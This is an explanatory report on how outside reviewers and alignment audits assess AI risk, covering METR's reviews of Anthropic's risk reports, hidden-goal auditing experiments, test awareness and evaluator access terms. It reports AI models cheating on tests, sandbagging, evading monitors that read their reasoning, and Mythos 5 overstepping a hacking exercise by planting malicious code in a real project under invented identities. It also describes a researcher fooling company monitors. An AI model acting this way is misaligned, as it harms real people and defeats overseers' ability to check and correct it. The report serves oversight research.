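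The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. While METR was measuring the models' abilities, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five, although METR did not use identical methods to detect cheating. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

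### A survey of sixteen employees

The survey was central to another of Anthropic's arguments, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. Their answers changed between the survey and the published result:

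| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic had contacted the five employees who did not answer "unlikely". It wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met it. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one.

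METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, also raises a concern about Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees. Anthropic had singled out those whose answers implied more risk, and employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

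The missing answer changed one of the 16 responses. The answer options were a larger problem, because the most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had ticked it straight away, the result would not have shown that the chance was very low.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option for less than 1% or a free choice of percentage.

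A better survey would still have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but a model might speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. Progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating any dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic again could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic also planned to correct the survey result, so METR wrote a second version without that objection. METR published both versions and advised people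 to read the original, which preserves a record of what Anthropic first submitted. Neither version covered Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

### A figure just below two

By August 2026 the reports had grown from about 60 pages to 186. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divided the case on misalignment into eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and listed limitations that amount to possible defeaters. One was that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. Anthropic also published Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. If they did, it thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its case depends heavily on the tests for hidden goals.

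*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company's overall rating of the risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, praised Anthropic for disclosing mistakes and alarming details it could have withheld, though he was presuming that it had not silently left out the worst.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

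METR had much wider access when it reviewed the section on automated research, as part of an eleven-week assessment that used extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which involves a doubling of the pace of progress.

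In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

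A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and the uncertainty in such measurements is far larger. METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess and may have been true, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below 2, when Anthropic privately thought it might already be above.

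The public can't check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, and evidence of how a company accelerated its research may indeed show competitors how to do the same. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

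### What a reviewer can learn from documents

A reviewer with the right documents can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. METR could see without running Opus 4.6 that "under 50%" does not mean "very low", and that an employee who gave no direct answer had not said no. A reviewer with both the private and public versions of a report can also compare them, as METR did with the factor of 2.

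Reviewers find it harder to check whether the documents are accurate. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into its models. METR learned about the pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning only because it asked for details and Anthropic looked again. Early in 2026, Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments on Opus 4.6 had flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill at sabotage. This made the model look slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the other experiments. Both corrections depended on Anthropic's candour, and a company that wanted to mislead a reviewer could have kept quiet.

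Testing a model directly reduces this dependence, but only if the reviewer does enough of it. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. Anthropic could also edit the summary, but METR had to approve the final text.

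METR's agreement on Opus 4.6 relied heavily on the model's uneventful public use. Evidence from public use comes too late for a decision about release, and it will never exist for a model that stays inside the company, such as the "Model 2" in the August report. The agreement is also weak evidence that review would catch a dangerous model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 probably lacked the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, so even a weak argument for their safety could have had the right conclusion. Reviewing a persuasive but mistaken report on a dangerous model would be a harder test.

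### Other developers

When Anthropic published its pilot, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete case on misalignment from any other frontier developer. Other companies have given METR access for different kinds of work. In 2025, OpenAI responded to a similar list of assumptions for GPT-5, and its responses made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR (2026) later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

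Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's company-level assessment in early 2026. METR wrote the argument itself, using evidence from the companies, so the public could not see how each company would have defended its own practices. Google DeepMind requires safety cases, but they go to an internal body for approval.

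## Alignment audits: testing a model for hidden goals

Anthropic's case for its models in August 2026 relied heavily on its tests for hidden goals, which had found no severe ones. Researchers call these investigations *alignment audits*, although developers often audit their own models.

Alignment audits are harder to design than tests for a dangerous ability. A tester can check whether a model can help someone grow a known virus by asking it about that virus. An auditor who suspects an unintended goal has to guess what the goal might be, find a situation where it would change the model's behaviour, and rule out ordinary explanations such as a misread instruction.

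### Where auditors look

Auditors usually begin by talking to the model and giving it tasks in which misbehaving would help it succeed. An auditor might ask Heron, the imaginary coding agent, to speed up a server that its monitoring software is slowing down. For this, the auditor only needs to be able to send messages and write the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

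Auditors benefit from having more control over the text, through techniques that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, or continue a passage of plain text outside any conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested these techniques because a model that hides something when it answers as an assistant may disclose it in another role.

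Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor who reads this reasoning may find a bad motive behind a harmless action. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis by the think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from such text. Auditors need the full text, but outsiders may get only a summary. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues had only summaries for Anthropic's Sonnet models in a study they published with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in August 2026.

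An auditor with access to the training data can look for the cause of a habit as well as the habit itself. If trainers rewarded Heron for speed, and the logging tool was disabled in many of the rewarded runs, the auditor has a likely explanation for the habit. This requires the data and a record of what the training rewarded, and developers guard both. Sometimes a model's outputs reveal part of its training data anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained one model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When their auditing agent had the model write users' messages, the model repeatedly wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the trained behavior from there.

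Interpretability methods examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing an answer. A *sparse autoencoder* separates activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. *Steering* adds a pattern to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes, and an *activation oracle* is a second model that describes activations in words. The auditor needs tools suited to the model, and either its weights or a service that exposes its activations. These methods can reveal things that don't appear in the model's written output. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal states indicated it was aware of transgressing as it did so.

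### The blind auditing experiments

An auditor who finds no hidden goal in an ordinary model can't tell whether the audit missed one. Researchers therefore plant a goal in a model and ask people who don't know the goal to look for it.

Marks and co-authors ran the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing *reward hacking*, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score in training even when the developers wanted something else. The model learned to do this, and they then trained it further to conceal its objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. The game is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the objective can't play again.

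A second game tested for hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere evaluated models that deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged". From the outside, such a model looks much like one that can't do better. UK AISI lists ten detection methods in the trial. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, *black-box* access, in which the auditor can only exchange text with the model, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

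### Automated auditors

People don't have time to test everything a frontier model might do, so Anthropic built AI agents to do much of the auditing and used them on its Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released one of these tools, Petri, as open source in October 2025. Petri turns a short description of a situation into a long conversation with the target model, then scores the transcript for anything concerning or bizarre. UK AISI used an early version of Petri to build tests for Sonnet 4.5.

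Anthropic also adapted its agents for a 2025 exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as reward hacking and unprompted whistleblowing. Running the same agent on both companies' models allows a direct comparison, which is seldom possible from the companies' separate reports. But a company is most likely to think of faults it has already seen in its own models, and a rival's models may have others. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other developers would see Petri's results as neutral. It has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth.

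Anthropic has tested whether its pre-release audit would catch a model working against the company. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the trial is good evidence that the audit would catch an open saboteur but provides little evidence about whether it would catch a secretive one.

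Sheshadri and colleagues set a harder test with 56 target models. Each had one of 14 habits, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each habit in some models with documents that described it and in others with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to admit to its habit, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the other half.

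An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers added one further tool at a time. The agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the habit |
|---|---|
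| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing users' messages or continuing plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model supplying varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing users' messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers trained a target mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Continuing plain text worked best on the document-trained models, probably because it resembles how they learned the habit.

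Interpretability tools raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The agent was partly to blame. In one case, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the target's habit of hard-coding answers to programming tests. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

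A more capable agent would probably have done better, and the researchers expect the gap between good tools and successful audits to narrow. But the main experiments targeted Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model than the frontier models of late 2026, and the agent could submit ten guesses and have them marked, which a real auditor can't do.

### When a model recognises the test

Alignment audits rely on a model behaving as it would elsewhere. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it. Such behaviour appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called this an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

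An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the model behaved better when it suspected a test, although a model could also mention a test without changing its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers had suppressed some of the model's internal features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. The speaker thought questions about causality remained. Suppressing a feature may also disturb computations unrelated to tests.

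A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for this, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript, and a second model then scores the findings. A score of six or more out of ten means the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it did. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts.

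The highest published figure comes from the UK government's AISI, whose *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

| Model | What counted as awareness | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Saying that it was in a test (Fortune) | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice (cheema) | 32% |
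| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI) | 96% |

The 13%, 43% and 96% figures can't be read as a single upward trend, because the testers counted different things in different situations. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is. Even so, a rate of 96% leaves an auditor very few runs for comparison. In a test of 500 runs, only 20 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider whether it is being tested, and a behavior that occurs once in 100 runs would probably not appear in those 20.

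Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic measures the model's awareness of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness affects its behavior. Suspecting a test could make the model's choices better or worse. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, though it doesn't ask Claude to ignore signs of one. A reader of the system card can't tell how close Mythos 5.2 comes to behaving the same way in both cases.

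OpenAI's models present similar difficulties. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that GPT-6 Astra was excellent at avoiding monitoring, and that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

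In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations might become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had compared that forecast with UK AISI's pre-release tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make a model easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

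The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures for this, along with 70 new scenarios, and a later version can run the target model inside the software that surrounds it in real use. Such changes remove clues that the model is being tested. But if the model then mentions tests less often, an auditor doesn't know whether it was fooled or still recognizes the test without saying so.

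### An attack on real people

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

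Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

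Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model believed that nobody could get hurt. In this case that belief was wrong when it mattered, and the model's own answers suggest that the mistake was not always sincere.

Newer models behaved better in the simulations. According to eWeek, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explained the improvement. Either could explain the drop. Mythos 5.1 is safer if training caused it, but if awareness did, the test has become less useful and the model may be no safer.

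### When a model recognises the auditor

The auditor's identity can affect the results too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the model the email address of whoever is logged in. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Code to present Claude with 280 users in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to really act that way.

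With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through, and it graded other answers slightly more harshly. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious. When the researchers tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

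In the main experiments on Claude, a judge model found that the models explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials and a test in only 1.5%. Older models mentioned the user's identity more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning traces, compared with fewer than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. But Anthropic had found that Sonnet 5, one of the two Claude models in the main experiments, mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, so these rates clearly depend a great deal on the task.

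The average shifts are small, and some are in a model's predictions about itself, which may not match its behavior. Zhong and colleagues did not find the shifts obviously harmful. But many alignment tests use invented names and companies, and would miss a behavior that appears only around particular real people. An auditor who logs in with a work address may get different answers than a stranger would, so it makes sense to repeat important tests under several identities.

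### What deeper access adds

The best tools in *AuditBench* only exchanged text with the target, which seems to weaken the argument for letting auditors see inside a model. But these tools needed control over the format of that text, which ordinary users don't get. Text alone was not enough in the sandbagging game, and it can't reveal a belief that a model acts on but doesn't write down. Anthropic could produce its 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 only because it could read the model's activations.

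To answer some questions, auditors need an account of how the developer trained the model, rather than the model's text or activations. METR, for example, learned of possible training pressure on Claude Opus 4's written reasoning by questioning Anthropic, not by reading the reasoning. An outside auditor's access to such answers depends on its contract with the developer.

Automated auditing is another reason reviewers need access. IAPS notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 helped to debug their own evaluation systems, which a misaligned model could have sabotaged. A reviewer can't check for sabotage from the final scores alone, and would need the code, the logs and a record of which parts an AI system had changed.

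### Planted goals, natural goals and clean results

Auditors probably succeed more often in auditing games than they would with real frontier models. Researchers plant a habit by training a model on a narrow set of examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity. A goal that grew out of many slightly mistaken rewards might not produce such a change, and no document in the training data would describe it. Players in a game also know that there is something to find, while an auditor of a new frontier model doesn't know whether it has any hidden goals, or how many.

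Natural faults may in one respect be easier to find than those in the AuditBench models, which were trained not to confess. A model that picks up a bad habit by accident may not hide it. In one UK AISI hacking test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, so no one had to look for the behavior. But the faults that remain after an audit are more likely to be less conspicuous, and AISI treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

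An audit can also find a fault but underestimate its severity. Before the attack on the open-source project, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly behind Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. In the same assessment, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 took reckless actions on behalf of users. In the later experiments, according to XenoSpectrum, both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic had apparently not foreseen how far the model's recklessness would go in a hacking task.

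A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goals. If real hidden goals were as hard to find as the hardest ones in AuditBench, an average audit would miss nearly four in five. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment, and "very unlikely" only after adding arguments about how it had trained the models and what it had learned from earlier ones. It attributed that month's rise in its overall risk rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

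Developers could make a clean result more informative by reporting how often the same audit catches goals planted in a model of similar ability. Treutlein and colleagues have done this for saboteur models that make no effort to hide. The detection rate for models trained to conceal their goals matters more. Ideally, people outside the audit team would plant those goals and mix in harmless models, so that the test also measures false alarms.

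## Outside auditors: access, independence and the right to publish

An outside auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show. The contract between them also determines whether the auditor may question staff, how long the work lasts and what the auditor may publish. Developers usually negotiate these contracts one at a time, and outsiders rarely see the terms. A reader who learns that an auditor agreed with a company may therefore not know how closely the auditor could look.

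### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. A level isn't a grade for the company, because a careful developer may have had a shallower audit than a careless one.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access and trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice; recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
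| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, checked continuously | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

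A company might claim that Heron, the imaginary coding agent, has no administrator rights. In an audit near the bottom of the scale, the company sends a list of Heron's permissions and the auditor checks that it supports the claim. With AAL-2 access, the auditor might inspect the permission system directly and ask engineers whether they ever make exceptions. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had prepared one copy of Heron for the audit while running a different one elsewhere. That would require knowing about every computer the company could use, and nobody has a practical way to find that out yet.

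Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong near AAL-1, because METR mainly judged documents that Anthropic had written. Two of METR's 2026 projects have features of AAL-2. One looked at four companies as a whole, and the other put evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to answer a single question. But in both projects, the companies kept some control over what METR could see or publish.

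### The Frontier Risk Report

The first project, METR's Frontier Risk Report, covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies let METR read their models' raw written reasoning and told it how fast they were progressing.

According to its progress report for March to June 2026, METR then did its own testing, using four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also studied incidents the companies had reported to it privately. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

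Next, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out in May. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the text but had no right to approve it. METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

METR expected the small rogue deployments it had found plausible to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

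METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Participants could withdraw silently, so a company that disliked its private report could have kept its participation out of the public one. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies besides the four named had started the process. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it called that judgment subjective.

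METR also held back to protect its working relationships. It challenged only some of the redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR said its relationships had influenced these decisions, which goes beyond the ordinary editorial caution of leaving out a weak claim, and readers can't judge the omitted claims for themselves. A commenter on METR's post thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

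METR nevertheless had more editorial independence than in earlier projects, where some companies could approve its reports before publication. It had also chosen the question and run many of the tests, so its conclusion, unlike that of a document review, did not depend on how well a company had argued its own case.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works at a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. METR tried a small version of this early in 2026, at the suggestion of someone at Anthropic. One METR researcher worked at Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but that monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An evaluator would be very unlikely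 to learn this from a written description of the monitors.

The larger assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staffed it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (credit for using Anthropic's models), which it used mostly to analyse data.

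METR got better access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on records and interviews instead. METR therefore knew a great deal about Anthropic's research but still depended on Anthropic's measurements of its models, which puts the assessment some way below the upper AALs.

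METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR, and its team was not unanimous. One benchmark analysis gave a lower estimate, 1.4, when it used models from all developers instead of Anthropic's alone. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

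METR found it harder to explain the acceleration than to measure it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but considered this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

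In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person who works 12 times faster doesn't produce better models 12 times faster, because experiments still wait for computing power and many fail.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much the speedup in algorithms can differ from the speedup in overall progress. If computing power and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

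Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's model weights the two equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Without extra computing power, doubling the pace would take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the staff's 12, but it depends on a very simple model, and the poll was imprecise.

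METR learned something from its access that outsiders could not see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in speed. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. METR's researchers had not foreseen the result. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

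But METR could not share most of what it had learned. The public version relies heavily on benchmark scores and omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. Cotra had to work from the same redacted text as everyone else.

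### New terms for evaluators

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 15 October, while the assessment was still under way. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning. It wanted evaluators who had expertise in frontier models, held no equity in the company and did not depend on it financially or operationally.

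Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in "narrow" categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

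These terms give METR more freedom than it had in its other work that year. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared five days after the announcement, but they had begun it under older terms and expected future work to have different ones.

| Work | What the company could do | What METR said or could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently before approving its information; redact or anonymise non-public details about itself | Mentioned those it considered highly relevant |
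| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication; redact any part | Reported that Anthropic had made none |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Could disclose whether there were any and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Terms announced on 15 October 2026 | Require redactions in categories set in advance | Can say whether it considers them justified |

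The new terms might not have made the acceleration assessment much more informative. Anthropic had removed evidence that could speed up other developers, and the example categories Сизов quotes don't clearly cover such evidence. However, they are only examples, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides what each category covers. A company that read "model architectures" broadly could remove a lot of information about training.

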